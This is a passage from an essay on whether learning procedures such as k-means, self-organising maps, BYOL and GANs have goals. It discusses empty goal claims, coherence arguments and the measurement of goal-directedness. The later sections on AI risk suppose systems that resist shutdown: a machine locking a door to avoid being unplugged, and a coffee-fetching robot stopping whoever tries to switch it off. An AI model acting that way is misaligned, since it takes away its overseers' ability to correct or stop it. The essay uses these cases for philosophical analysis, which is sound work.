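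Too many methods satisfy all the conditions. Kuroda and colleagues prove that there are uncountably many, and that there is no most detailed method whose hierarchy always contains those of all the others. But every qualifying method recovers groups that are separated widely enough. I think this is the best argument for talking about "finding the structure", because a description that stays the same when the method changes depends less on who chose the method.

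### Separating the causes of variation

Other programs try to recover the separate factors behind the data, such as the size, colour and position of an object in a set of pictures. The instruction to learn is no more definite for these programs. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that recovering the factors is impossible without assumptions about both the models and the data.

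To see why, suppose size and brightness vary independently and follow the same bell curve. Their sum and difference, suitably rescaled, then also vary independently and follow that curve. A model built on the sum and difference accounts for the pictures exactly as well as one built on size and brightness, so a program given only the pictures can't determine which is right. The theorem extends this to any independent factors with a continuous distribution, which always have infinitely many such alternatives.

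Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. A model's random starting point and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the choice of success measure sometimes affects which models appear to have separated the factors.

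Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) present *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* as a challenge to this pessimism. They prove that a program can recover the factors if each one changes the data in a direction at right angles to the others, every combination of values is possible, and some technical conditions hold. But they make the right angles part of the definition of a factor, and though that may be a good definition, somebody still has to supply it.

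### Success without an answer key

Some results are still better than others. An analyst with no labels can remove some of the data and see whether the remaining points are grouped the same way. If the analyst removes any one of the points 0, 1, 9 and 10, k-means with two groups still separates the low points from the high ones. With 0, 3, 6 and 9 it returns {0, 3} and {6, 9}, but without the 9, the point at 3 fits equally well with 0 or with 6. K-means set to find two groups returns two whether or not the data contain them, and this check helps to tell those cases apart.

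New data provide another check. If the next point is 9, the loss is 1.42 for the model with two bell curves and 2.82 for the model with one. If the next point is 5, the losses are 40.7 and 2.43, and the two groups begin to look like an accident of a small sample.

Analysts can also look for evidence outside the program's training data. Medical researchers who group cancer patients by gene activity often compare how long patients in each group survive. A clear difference supports the idea that the groups are distinct types of the disease. To test a program that generates realistic patient records, analysts can train one predictor on real records and another on generated ones, then measure how much worse the second performs.

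These checks make "it has learned something" a claim that can be tested, but they don't turn learning into a single objective. A program that puts everything in one group passes the stability check perfectly and is useless, so the analyst also has to consider what the result is for. Grouping animals by species and grouping them by breed can both be correct, because they serve different purposes.

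### Do the designers' choices count as supervision?

*The illusion of unsupervised learning* argues that no learning is unsupervised, because supervision is anything that steers a model in a particular direction, including the existence of the data, the class of models and the learning algorithm. It asks why a person who labels pictures counts as a supervisor when a person who decides how to represent those pictures as points does not.

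The units used to represent unlabelled data can determine which groups an algorithm finds. Suppose four weather stations stand at the corners of a hillside, either 0 or 4 kilometres east and either 0 or 300 metres up. If the altitude is in hundreds of metres, it runs from 0 to 3, and k-means with two groups separates west from east. If it is in units of 50 metres, it runs from 0 to 6, and k-means separates low from high.

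A word that covers everything that steers a model can't distinguish one way of training from another. It is still useful to know whether people had to write an answer for each example. An engineer's choices also leave much of the result unknown. For example, picking k-means and a unit of brightness doesn't tell the engineer which of a million photographs will be grouped together.

The essay applies the same reasoning to people, since evolution gave them senses, pleasures and pains. If that is supervision, even a toddler who spends her day exploring is supervised. The argument is more modestly useful for the question of goals, as a reason to look back to the designers, who chose the loss and the model class and can usually say what they wanted from them.

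### Learning without a single loss

For many procedures, "to learn" is shorthand for "to lower this particular loss", and the longer phrase is better. But some procedures learn without descending any single loss.

Gradient descent pushes each parameter down the slope of a single loss. This means that if a small change in parameter A alters the push on parameter B by some amount, the same change in B must alter the push on A by the same amount. If the two amounts differ in a learning procedure, it isn't following the slopes of any loss.

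The self-organising map, which Teuvo Kohonen developed in the 1980s, fails this check. It consists of a row or grid of units, each with a position among the data. For every data point, the nearest unit moves part of the way towards it, and its neighbours in the grid move too, usually less far. Neighbouring units come to represent similar data, so the grid becomes a kind of map.

Three units sit in a row at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with neighbours moving at half strength and a step size of 0.1. A data point at 0.9 moves the third unit to 0.81 and the middle one to 0.52, and the first stays put. If the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shifting the middle unit slightly changes the average push on the first unit by 0.15 times the shift. Shifting the first unit slightly changes the average push on the middle one by only 0.0375 times the shift. The amounts differ because the middle unit's position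 affects how far its territory stretches to the right, and every point in that territory also pulls on the first unit.

If the neighbours don't move, both numbers are 0.075, and the procedure goes back to lowering the average squared distance, much as k-means does. Engineers usually shrink the neighbourhood during training, so a self-organising map may have no loss function for most of its training and acquire one near the end. It would be odd, though, to say that it acquired a goal at that moment.

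### Two networks that train each other

*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) presents BYOL, a method for learning useful descriptions of images. BYOL makes two altered versions of each picture, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours. An *online* network receives one version and a *target* network receives the other. The online network has an extra part, the predictor, which predicts the target network's output. Gradient descent adjusts the online network to improve this prediction. The target network's parameters are instead a moving average of the online network's past parameters, so they change more slowly.

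If both networks gave the same output for every picture, the method would get a perfect score for its predictions, but its descriptions would be worthless. This didn't happen in the experiments. A simple classifier that used the descriptions from a standard-sized network correctly identified 74.3% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Grill and colleagues suggest that training avoids the worthless solution because the target network's updates don't follow the gradient of the loss. They hypothesise, without proving it, that the whole procedure is not gradient descent on any loss.

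A much simplified version makes this plausible. Suppose the online network outputs 2, the predictor multiplies that by 0.5, and the target network outputs 1. The prediction is perfect, so the loss is zero and gradient descent changes nothing. The training procedure then moves the target a tenth of the way towards the online network's output, to 1.1, which raises the loss, here the squared error, to 0.01. The simplified version also fails the check on slopes, since shifting the target changes how the predictor moves, but shifting the predictor doesn't change how the target moves.

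*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* says that "BYOL's goal is to learn a representation" for use in later tasks. This sensibly describes what the designers wanted, but it would mislead as a description of the procedure, because the loss formula doesn't measure usefulness and its value is lowest when the representation is useless.

### Two losses that oppose each other

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network produces fake data and another tries to distinguish the fakes from real data. Graves and Clancy compare them to a forger and a detective. The detective's loss falls when it spots fakes, and the forger's falls when its fakes pass as real.

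Real savanna sentences, for example, have "lion" in the gap 70% of the time. If the forger writes "lion" 50% of the time, and half of all sentences are fakes, the best possible detective gives a "lion" sentence a $0.7/(0.7+0.5) = 58\%$ chance of being real and a "cheetah" sentence 37.5%. The forger therefore gains by writing "lion" more often. If it writes "lion" 90% of the time, the figures become 44% and 75%, and it gains by writing "cheetah" more often. At 70%, both figures are 50% and neither network can improve. This is an *equilibrium*, in which the forger has matched the data.

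In a generative adversarial network, neither the generator's loss nor the discriminator's has to fall over the course of training. The discriminator does well early on, when the fakes are poor, but if training succeeds, it ends up doing no better than chance at telling them from real data.

The networks might not reach the equilibrium either. In *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) point out that gradient descent is no longer guaranteed to converge to a local minimum when several losses interact. In the simplest example, one player adjusts $x$ to make $xy$ small and the other adjusts $y$ to make it large. The equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$. If they start at $x = 1$, $y = 0$ and both take steps of 0.1 times the slope, they spiral outwards, and after 100 steps their distance from the equilibrium has grown from 1 to 1.64. With infinitely small steps, they would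 circle at a distance of 1 for ever.

### Can an equilibrium or a falling quantity stand in for a goal?

A defender of goals could answer that a procedure can have a goal without having a loss in the strict sense. It might be enough that the procedure moves toward an equilibrium, or that some quantity always falls as it runs.

Sometimes this works. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) describes *potential games*, in which players who each descend their own loss are together descending one function. If one player adjusts $x$, the other adjusts $y$, and both have the loss $(x-y)^2$, we can describe them about equally well as two players or as one procedure that closes the gap. In the savanna example, too, if the detective became perfect again after every move by the forger, the forger would be descending a fixed measure of the difference between fake and real sentences. We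 could then use the equilibrium to predict where training was going.

For ordinary GANs, we can infer from the equilibrium only where training will stay if it gets there. Letcher and colleagues divide the movement in such games into a part that behaves like descent on one function and a part that behaves like an orbit, along which some quantity stays constant. They use this division to design a correction that helps training find stable equilibria. The need for a correction is some evidence that uncorrected training doesn't reliably head toward them.

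BYOL raises a different difficulty. Its possible equilibria include a worthless one in which every image gets the same representation. Counting every equilibrium as a goal would make this one a goal too, while counting only the useful ones would make BYOL's goals depend on what we find useful.

The appeal to a falling quantity has strong mathematical support. *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) proves that a wide class of learning rules, those that improve some numerical measure of performance over a period of time, can be rewritten as natural gradient descent on a suitable loss. Natural gradient descent multiplies the slope of the loss by a matrix that redefines distances between parameter settings, and so changes which direction counts as steepest.

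The matrix gives the theorem a lot of freedom. Suppose that straight downhill is the direction $(1, 0)$ and a learning rule moves by $(1, 5)$, five times as far sideways as down. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 5 & 26 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the matrix is of the permitted kind, so the rule is taking the steepest route down after all. Any step that goes downhill even slightly has a matrix like this.

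We can also choose the quantity after seeing what happens. Suppose a programming mistake makes every parameter of a network shrink by 1% at each step until the network is useless. The parameters' distance from zero falls at every step, and the updates are gradient descent on that distance. If a falling quantity were enough to give training a goal, this training would have had the goal of ruining the network.

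Naming a falling quantity in advance lets us predict how k-means will behave. The sum of squared distances never rises, so the program can't leave a grouping for a better one and later return to it. There are only seven ways to divide four points into two groups, so a run on four points must soon stop. A single run that went round in circles would refute both predictions. They follow from the sum of squares, and neither would follow if we replaced it with "to learn".

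## Checking that the claim could be false

A few steps of k-means could disprove the claim that the run will never return to a grouping it has left. The claim that the program has a goal is much harder to refute, because any behaviour perfectly serves some goal. Philosophers and computer scientists have raised versions of this objection since at least 1950.

### A machine that prints 0110

Suppose a machine prints 0110 whenever someone presses its button. If we assign a utility of 1 to the output 0110 and 0 to every other output, the machine gets the highest possible utility every time, which makes it a perfect maximiser.

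If the system had printed 1011, we could have assigned the utility of 1 to 1011 instead. We could do the same for any of the 16 possible four-digit binary outputs, so the claim that the system "maximises some utility function" rules out none of them. This is an *empty goal claim*, meaning one that no behaviour of the system could show to be false.

"It prefers ones", by contrast, could be false. If the utility is the number of ones, a perfect maximiser prints 1111, so the claim excludes the other 15 outputs. The machine prints 0110, which scores 2 out of a possible 4, so the claim is false. It is still more useful than the first claim, because we learned something about the machine by testing it.

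The utility function for 0110 does have content. Someone who announced it before the first press would also have correctly ruled out 15 outputs. But they would have had to know what the machine prints, and then they could have just said "it prints 0110".

The same problem arises with more complicated behaviour. If the machine's output can depend on whether it is dark or light, there are $16 \times 16 = 256$ rules it could follow. A machine following any of them is a perfect maximiser if we assign a utility of 1 to whatever its rule prescribes for the current light. Even a machine that tosses a coin for each digit is a perfect maximiser if every output has the same utility.

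### Taylor's objection and its successors

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, and an observer may interpret a great deal of behaviour that way. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that even their definition of behaviour was too broad. They counted any change in an object relative to its surroundings, so a static boulder would show "behaviour" whenever a bird flew past.

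Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly relying on human purposes. We say that a torpedo seeks the ship partly because we know why navies build torpedoes. An observer who saw only its movements might equally say that it seeks the engine noise or the explosion.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their earlier paper. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes an example from the reply, in which a car follows a man along a road in order to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener ask what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a human or a mechanism is driving.

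The claim about the car could be false. If the man crosses the road and the car carries straight on, that counts against the claim, and an observer can check this without knowing who or what is driving. But Taylor's difficulty about which goal to state remains. Until the car catches the man, its goal might be only to keep him in its headlights.

Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they tried to infer goals from behaviour automatically. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program is given an agent's actions and calculates which rewards would explain them. A classical result is that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with every system whose outputs we treat as decisions, because no choice can be a mistake if all outcomes are worth the same. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to Stuart Russell's work in 1998 and to Ng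 and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). With the 0110 trick, somebody has to fit the utility function to the output, but the zero reward fits all 16 outputs without adjustment.

Preferring the simplest explanation may not be enough to identify a system's goal, even if we also require the explanation to predict something. We need that requirement because simplicity alone would select the zero reward, since no reward is simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann state their conclusion in the title of their 2018 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

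If a system may be irrational, it can be hard to tell what its goal is. Suppose a chess program loses every game as quickly as the rules allow. Its goal could be to lose, and it is very good at it, or its goal could be to win, and it always picks the worst move for that purpose. Both descriptions predict the same move in every position, so watching more games won't help us choose between them. Choosing the simpler one won't help either, because they are about equally simple.

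The choice matters more with people. A woman who has smoked every day for twenty years may want to smoke, or she may want to stop and keep failing. The first explanation is simpler, but it may well be wrong.

### Thermostats, rocks and frames

Abel and colleagues conclude that a system has a goal only relative to a *frame*, a set of choices an observer must make before judging. Their example is a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which perfectly fits the description "its goal is to set the temperature to 20." Likewise, a rock could have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it's a rock.

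To dismiss these goals as meaningless, an observer needs a principle about which goals count, and the rock's behaviour doesn't supply one. That principle is part of the frame, as are the observer's decisions about where the system ends, which variables to treat as causes, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For a working thermostat, the observer could include the heater in the system or leave it out. The thermostat turns the heating on and off by the same rule all winter, so it adapts if any change in output counts, but not if only a change of rule does.

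Abel and colleagues call the choice of reference point arbitrary, which could suggest that people who attribute a goal to a system are only reporting their own taste.

Velocity depends on a frame of reference, but it isn't a matter of taste. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 metres per second is moving at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Once people agree on the frame, anyone who measures carefully gets the same answer. Goals can work like this too. Suppose the frame says that a thermostat has a goal only if it responds when someone turns the dial down to 18. A working thermostat passes this test and a broken one fails, and anyone can check by turning the dial.

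The comparison has limits. Physicists can convert a speed from the train's frame to the ground's by adding 30, but we have no formula for converting judgements about goals from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a precise definition of frames to later work. The choice of frame also matters more for goals than for speeds. Physicists can predict a collision equally well in the train's frame or the ground's, but we can't use a frame that allows every goal to distinguish a rock from a thermostat.

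A claim about a goal is arbitrary if the observer chooses the frame after seeing the behaviour, to make the claim come out true. If the observer states the frame first, the claim is still relative to that frame, but it can be false. Similarly, a driver caught doing 90 in a 50 zone can't defend himself by saying he was at rest relative to his passenger, because everyone knew beforehand that the limit meant speed relative to the road.

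Some researchers have tried to make the relativity mathematically precise. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) starts from a position close to Dennett's and proposes a framework for relating a system's mechanism to descriptions of its goals and beliefs. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) gives a test for whether a physical system can be interpreted as solving a particular partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent can't see the whole situation, such as steering a ship in fog. The system passes if its dynamics are consistent with having beliefs about what it can't see and acting as well as possible on those beliefs.

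The paper proposes to call the pair of system and problem an agent, so nobody can make the claim without stating the frame. The claim can still be uninformative. If the problem gives zero reward for everything, every action is optimal, and even a rock paired with that problem should count as an agent.

### Do intelligent systems have to have goals?

Empty goal claims matter most in debates about whether AI is dangerous. One attempt to show mathematically that a very intelligent system must pursue goals relies on *coherence theorems*. According to these theorems, anyone whose choices break certain rules is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation.

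For example, suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 euro for any swap he likes. He starts with A, swaps it for C, swaps that for B, and swaps that for A. He now has the same stamp he would have had without trading, and 3 euros less.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem. If a person's choices between gambles obey a few rules, the person is choosing as though to maximise the average value of some utility function, which economists call *expected utility*. A system much cleverer than people shouldn't break these rules in ways that people can spot, because it could spot those mistakes too. It should therefore look to us like a maximiser of expected utility, and many people think such maximisers are dangerous.

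In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) accepts that it would look like one but denies that we can infer anything about its goals from this. His argument generalises the 0110 trick. Any system maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the system would do next, given everything that has happened so far.

His examples include a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated list of actions. Each maximises some utility function, and there is no particular way to exploit them as a dealer could exploit the stamp collector. But none of them has a goal in the ordinary sense.

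The theorems have so little force here because they don't say what counts as an outcome. The collector has wasted 3 euros if outcomes are stamps and money, but if they are whole afternoons, he may have preferred spending 3 euros on an afternoon of swapping to staying at home. Shah says the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can be more interesting when outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment. But he sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would be about snapshots, and such functions leave out some of what people care about. For example, if a man promised his doctor he would walk home, a snapshot of him in his armchair afterward doesn't show whether he walked or took a taxi.

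Shah defends using a twitching robot in an argument about superintelligence. He says such a robot could be intelligent in principle, if it contained a very accurate model of the world that had no effect on its movements. He wholeheartedly agrees that nobody would build one, but that is a fact about people and doesn't follow from the theorems.

### Replies to Shah

In his reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez agrees that maximising expected utility doesn't show that a system is goal-directed, because every object in the universe perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. He thinks we should instead ask whether it's a good idea to model the object as an expected utility maximiser. If so, the object's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the person using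 the model. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance. Maximum entropy goal-directedness quantifies the same idea by measuring how well a utility function predicts a system's choices.

Katja Grace gives a bolder reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), published by the research group AI Impacts. AI Impacts agrees in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that coherence is consistent with any behaviour and doesn't logically require goals. But there can still be pressure towards goal-directed behaviour without a logical requirement for it.

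A delivery program that wants parcels to arrive early, but has circular preferences between routes, would deliver more of them early if it removed the circularity. If it can change itself, it has a reason to do so. The twitching robot has no such reason, because the change wouldn't improve anything it cares about. Such a pressure therefore seems to act on systems that already care about outcomes, and it can't explain why a system would start to care about them.

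Another reply is that training provides that explanation. If engineers reward a program according to what happens in the world, training will tend to remove policies that go round in circles, however well those policies satisfy some strange utility function. I think this is a good argument for many systems trained by reinforcement learning. But it depends mostly on the engineers' choice of reward, so we would need a different argument for a system trained without rewards.

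### Where the meaning of "goal" changes

AI Impacts set out the original argument in steps, which makes its weak point easier to find. The argument starts from the claim that a system does best to give consistent values to whatever it cares about and maximise the expected total. Advanced AI will therefore roughly maximise expected utility, which is nearly the same as being goal-directed. Since highly intelligent goal-directed agents are dangerous, it concludes that advanced AI will be too.

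The problem is the phrase "pretty much the same". The 0110 machine maximises expected utility, but the danger comes from systems that make plans and protect them. An argument that moves from maximising expected utility to making and protecting plans changes the meaning of "goal".

Suppose someone will unplug the machine after 10 more prints, but by skipping one print it could lock the door and go on to print 0110 a thousand times. A system that wanted as many copies of 0110 as possible would lock the door. Our machine prints ten copies and stops. That refutes "it wants as many copies as possible", but it doesn't refute the utility function we fitted to the machine, which gives a 1 to whatever the machine does, including leaving the door unlocked. If a utility function fits a system only in this way, we can't infer from it whether the system will resist being switched off.

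Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* is a classic source for the idea that AI systems will resist changes to their goals. Shah observes that Omohundro starts by defining an AI as something that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. Omohundro's conclusions may well follow, but only for systems that meet that definition.

The warning that a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic needs the same care. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to some histories of the world and 0 to the rest, and mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the only harm is a sore toe. Catastrophe becomes plausible when the mistake concerns a broad concept, such as what makes a human life go well, and the system uses that concept to plan.

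In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah uses the name "Misspecified Goal argument" for the worry that very intelligent systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals, and so will work against us if those goals are even slightly wrong. He explains what "goal" has to mean here by comparing two programs that play noughts and crosses, one that reads the rules and looks ahead for the best move and one that looks up its move in a giant table.

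The two programs play identically until somebody changes the rules so that three in a row *loses*. The program that reads the rules still plays perfectly, but the one with the table now loses to almost anybody. If we had assumed that both were trying to win, we would have been right about how the first would play under the new rules and wrong about the second. Arguments about AI risk need this kind of prediction about new situations. For example, we might fear that a robot sent for coffee will stop the first person who tries to switch it off, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off.

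Shah also suggests that people may talk about goals because they don't understand how a system works and have no other model of it. People once explained the complexity of living things by a designer's intentions, and after Darwin they could make much more detailed predictions without assuming a designer. If we say a system has a goal mostly because we don't understand it, we shouldn't rely on that description for confident predictions about extreme situations.

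This doesn't refute the case for worrying about AI. Shah agrees that the Misspecified Goal argument holds if the AI has goals. A commenter on his essay argues that people will be tempted to build agents that are better than humans at achieving goals, and that others will build their own to compete. Shah calls this a good argument. It gives a reason to expect goals in the demanding sense, and evidence about what companies build could count for or against it.

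### Three ways to make the claim less empty

One remedy is to restrict which goals count. For the 0110 machine, admitting only utility functions that depend on the number of ones excludes no outputs, because a function that gives 1 to outputs with exactly two ones fits 0110, and a similar function fits every other output. If we admit only functions that always rise or always fall with the number of ones, only 1111 and 0000 remain. The claim "it maximises some admissible utility function" then excludes the other 14 of the 16 outputs, including 0110, so the claim is false for this machine.

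A restriction can exclude real preferences. For example, someone who takes two sugars in her tea and dislikes both one and three has a real preference, but a rule that preferences must always rise or always fall with the amount of sugar would exclude it. The restriction has to suit the kind of system, and whoever proposes it should be able to explain why it does.

We could also penalise complicated goals. Imagine a robot on a square floor of 100 tiles. On each tile it can move in one of four directions or stay put, so listing its move for every tile takes about 232 bits. Suppose it always takes the shortest route to its charging point, moving sideways before it moves up or down. We can then describe the same moves with about 7 bits to name the charging tile, plus a short route-finding rule that is the same for any destination. There are about $8 \times 10^{69}$ possible lists of moves, and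 only 100 of them fit the claim that the robot heads for some tile in this way.

A utility function doesn't shorten the description of a robot that follows a random list, because the function has to repeat the whole list. It doesn't shorten the description of the 0110 machine either, since picking out 0110 takes 4 bits whether we call it the machine's favourite output or just its output. So the penalty works well against utility functions copied from the behaviour.

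It works less well against behaviour that is already simple. "It wants to twitch" is a very short description of the twitching robot, but "it twitches" is shorter and predicts just as much. A fair comparison is therefore between the goal and the best description that doesn't mention one. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also remains, because a chess program that wants to lose and one that is hopeless at winning take about equally long to describe.

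A third remedy is to exclude goals about the system's own outputs. Shah wants "human well-being" to count as a goal, but not "pick actions that start with the letter A", and says he doesn't know how to draw the line in theory. Excluding goals about outputs seems to draw it in about the right place, and it rules out printing 0110 as a goal of the 0110 machine.

Fernandez's utility function avoids this rule because it concerns the consequences of behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. We could say that the machine's goal is for a piece of paper to have 0110 on it. We can test this claim. Suppose a fault in the printer flips the first digit, so that the machine sends 0110 and the paper shows 1110. A system that had this goal and could see the paper would start sending 1110, but this machine keeps sending 0110.

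Excluding outputs altogether is probably too strict, though. A dancer practising a jump has a goal that concerns her own movements. Unlike the machine, she will use her muscles differently on a slippery floor to get the same jump. The fault in the printer is therefore a better test than excluding outputs, because it shows whether the system changes what it does to reach the same result.

### Readings of "its goal is to learn"

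The claim "its goal is to learn" is as empty as the utility function for 0110 if any outcome counts as learning. A program that finds groups in the data would have learned the groups, one that stores a copy of every item would have learned the items, and one that gives every picture the same description would have learned that they are all pictures.

Other readings can be false. A good case for testing them is the program that memorises the points 0, 1, 9 and 10 by narrowing four bell curves around them. As the variance of each curve falls from 0.25 to 0.01, the average loss on the four points drops from 1.49 to 0.003, but the loss on a new point at 9.5 rises from 1.42 to 11.8.

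| What "its goal is to learn" might mean | What would refute it | Is it true of the program with four curves? |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever it ends up with is what it set out to learn | Nothing | Yes |
| Training lowers a loss that somebody named in advance | The loss fails to fall | Yes |
| It gets better at predicting new data of the same kind | Its loss on new data fails to fall | No |
| It does what it can to learn more | It ignores a chance to learn | No, since it would not open a file of new points left in its folder |

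Restricting the admissible goals rules out the first reading, because the speaker must then say which loss or kind of prediction they mean. The reading about a loss is still admissible, and it is often true of the training procedure. It also remains acceptable under a penalty on complexity, because the k-means loss takes one line of mathematics to state, while a list of which of two groups each of a million photographs belongs to takes up to a million bits. But the rule "assign each photograph to the nearer centre, then average" is just as short, so the saving gives us no reason to talk about a goal rather than a method.

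A strict ban on goals about the system's own outputs would rule out nearly every reading of unsupervised learning, because the result is usually an output, such as a set of centres or a table of probabilities. A rule that excludes only goals that amount to a list of outputs would still allow "put the centres close to the photographs". That goal is about more than the centres, because different photographs require different centres.

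The interpretation about new data is the one most users should care about, and it's the easiest to check. However, "it learns" already expresses the same claim. We can establish that a program has succeeded in improving its predictions without deciding whether it was trying to.

The word "goal" adds the most in the last reading, which predicts that the system will try to overcome an obstacle to its learning. If half the photographs are too dark to use, the system should look for better ones. K-means instead sorts the dark photographs along with the rest and stops when the groups no longer change.

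## Measuring whether a goal helps to predict behaviour

A claim about a system's goal can pass a test and still be of little use for predicting behaviour. If a mouse can go left or right and reaches the cheese 51% of the time, "it wants the cheese" fits slightly better than "it wants to avoid the cheese", but it predicts the mouse's next move barely better than a coin toss. Several researchers have tried to measure how much assuming a goal improves predictions.

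### The mouse and the cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps.

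1. Choose a *decision variable*, which is what the system controls, and a *target variable*, which is the feature of the world it may be steering towards. Here the decision is left or right, and the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese. The utility function gives 1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.
2. For every average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. An average of 0.6 means reaching the cheese 80% of the time, and the most random way to do that is to succeed 80% of the time on each side. A mouse that always succeeded on the left and succeeded 60% of the time on the right would have the same average, but its moves would be easier to predict.
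3. Use each of these policies to predict the real mouse. The score of a policy is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the move that the mouse made. Keep the best score.
4. Subtract the score of a coin toss.

If $q$ is the probability with which a policy goes to the cheese, the result is

$$\max_q\,[0.8\ln q + 0.2\ln(1-q)] - \ln 0.5.$$

The part in brackets is −0.53 when $q$ is 0.7, −0.54 when $q$ is 0.9, and at its highest, −0.50, when $q$ is 0.8. A coin toss scores −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19 *nats*, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. A mouse that never missed the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

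The randomness in step 2 keeps the observer from assuming anything about the mouse beyond the goal and how well the mouse achieves it. Because the calculation covers every level of success, a clumsy mouse can still count as goal-directed. Doubling all the utilities also doesn't change the result.

Even a score of 0.19 adds up to strong evidence over many moves. If 40 of the mouse's 50 moves are towards the cheese, that record is about 15,000 times as probable under the goal-based prediction as under coin tosses.

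A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure whether a system's results are likely to be an accident. They mention that anyone who objects can put a minus sign in front of the score in such cases.

Sometimes the observer suspects that a system has a goal but doesn't know which. For instance, a company might worry that its recommendation program is changing users' tastes but not know in which direction. The observer can then take the highest score over all utility functions of the target. In the mouse example there are only three to consider, because the mouse can prefer the cheese, avoid it or not care.

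In a small experiment, MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best policy for crossing a windy grid beside a cliff. When the goal was a single square, the policy scored 37.8 measured against its own reward. When they widened the goal to three squares, the score fell to 16.8, because more policies do well at an easier task, which makes success weaker evidence of a goal. The score over all utility functions stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal narrower than the official one described its behaviour better.

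### A classifier with the same score as the mouse

Suppose a program labels photographs "cat" or "dog", and every photograph clearly shows which animal it is. The decision is the label, and the target is whether the label is right. If the program is right 80% of the time, the formula and the result, 0.19, are the same as for the mouse.

Suppose the photograph sorter uses k-means to divide a large collection into two groups, and the groups match night and day for 80% of the photographs. Its score for the goal of separating night from day is then also 0.19, although nothing in its loss concerns night or day.

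A program that ignores the photographs can do just as well. If 80% of the photographs show cats, a program that always answers "cat" is right 80% of the time and scores 0.19 for the goal of getting the label right. The same program scores 0 on a collection with equal numbers of cats and dogs.

One limit that MacDermott and colleagues list for their measure is that a score depends on the situations in which the behaviour was observed. A goal that fits those situations may fail in others. In CoinRun, for example, "go to the coin" and "go right" predicted the policy's moves equally well during training. So a high score is good evidence that a goal summarises what a system did, but much weaker evidence of what it will do when conditions change.

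### Three targets for a text predictor

The choice of target matters even more. Suppose a program fills gaps in sentences about the savanna with "lion" or "cheetah", which are equally common. Each sentence contains a clue that settles the answer. The program always gives the same answer to the same sentence, and it is right 80% of the time. We can compare it with a program that writes "lion" whatever the sentence says.

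| Target | Program that is right 80% of the time | Program that always writes "lion" |
|---|---|---|
| The completed text | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| A match with the hidden word | 0.19 | 0 |
| The number of lions in the savanna | 0 | 0 |

Both programs get the top score for the completed text. Every deterministic system would, because we can fit a utility function to whatever it writes, as we did for the machine that prints 0110. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text wouldn't be very insightful.

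Both programs score 0 when the target is the number of lions, because neither can affect that number while it fills gaps in a fixed set of sentences. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a target it cannot influence. If people read the sentences and acted on them, the proof would no longer apply.

Only the match with the hidden word distinguishes the two programs. "Its goal is to predict the hidden word" is therefore informative, because it is false of the program that always writes "lion". But with two options and a clue in every sentence, we can calculate the score from the accuracy alone. Someone who already knows that the program is right 80% of the time learns nothing more from its score of 0.19. Nor does the score show that the program would do anything to stay accurate.

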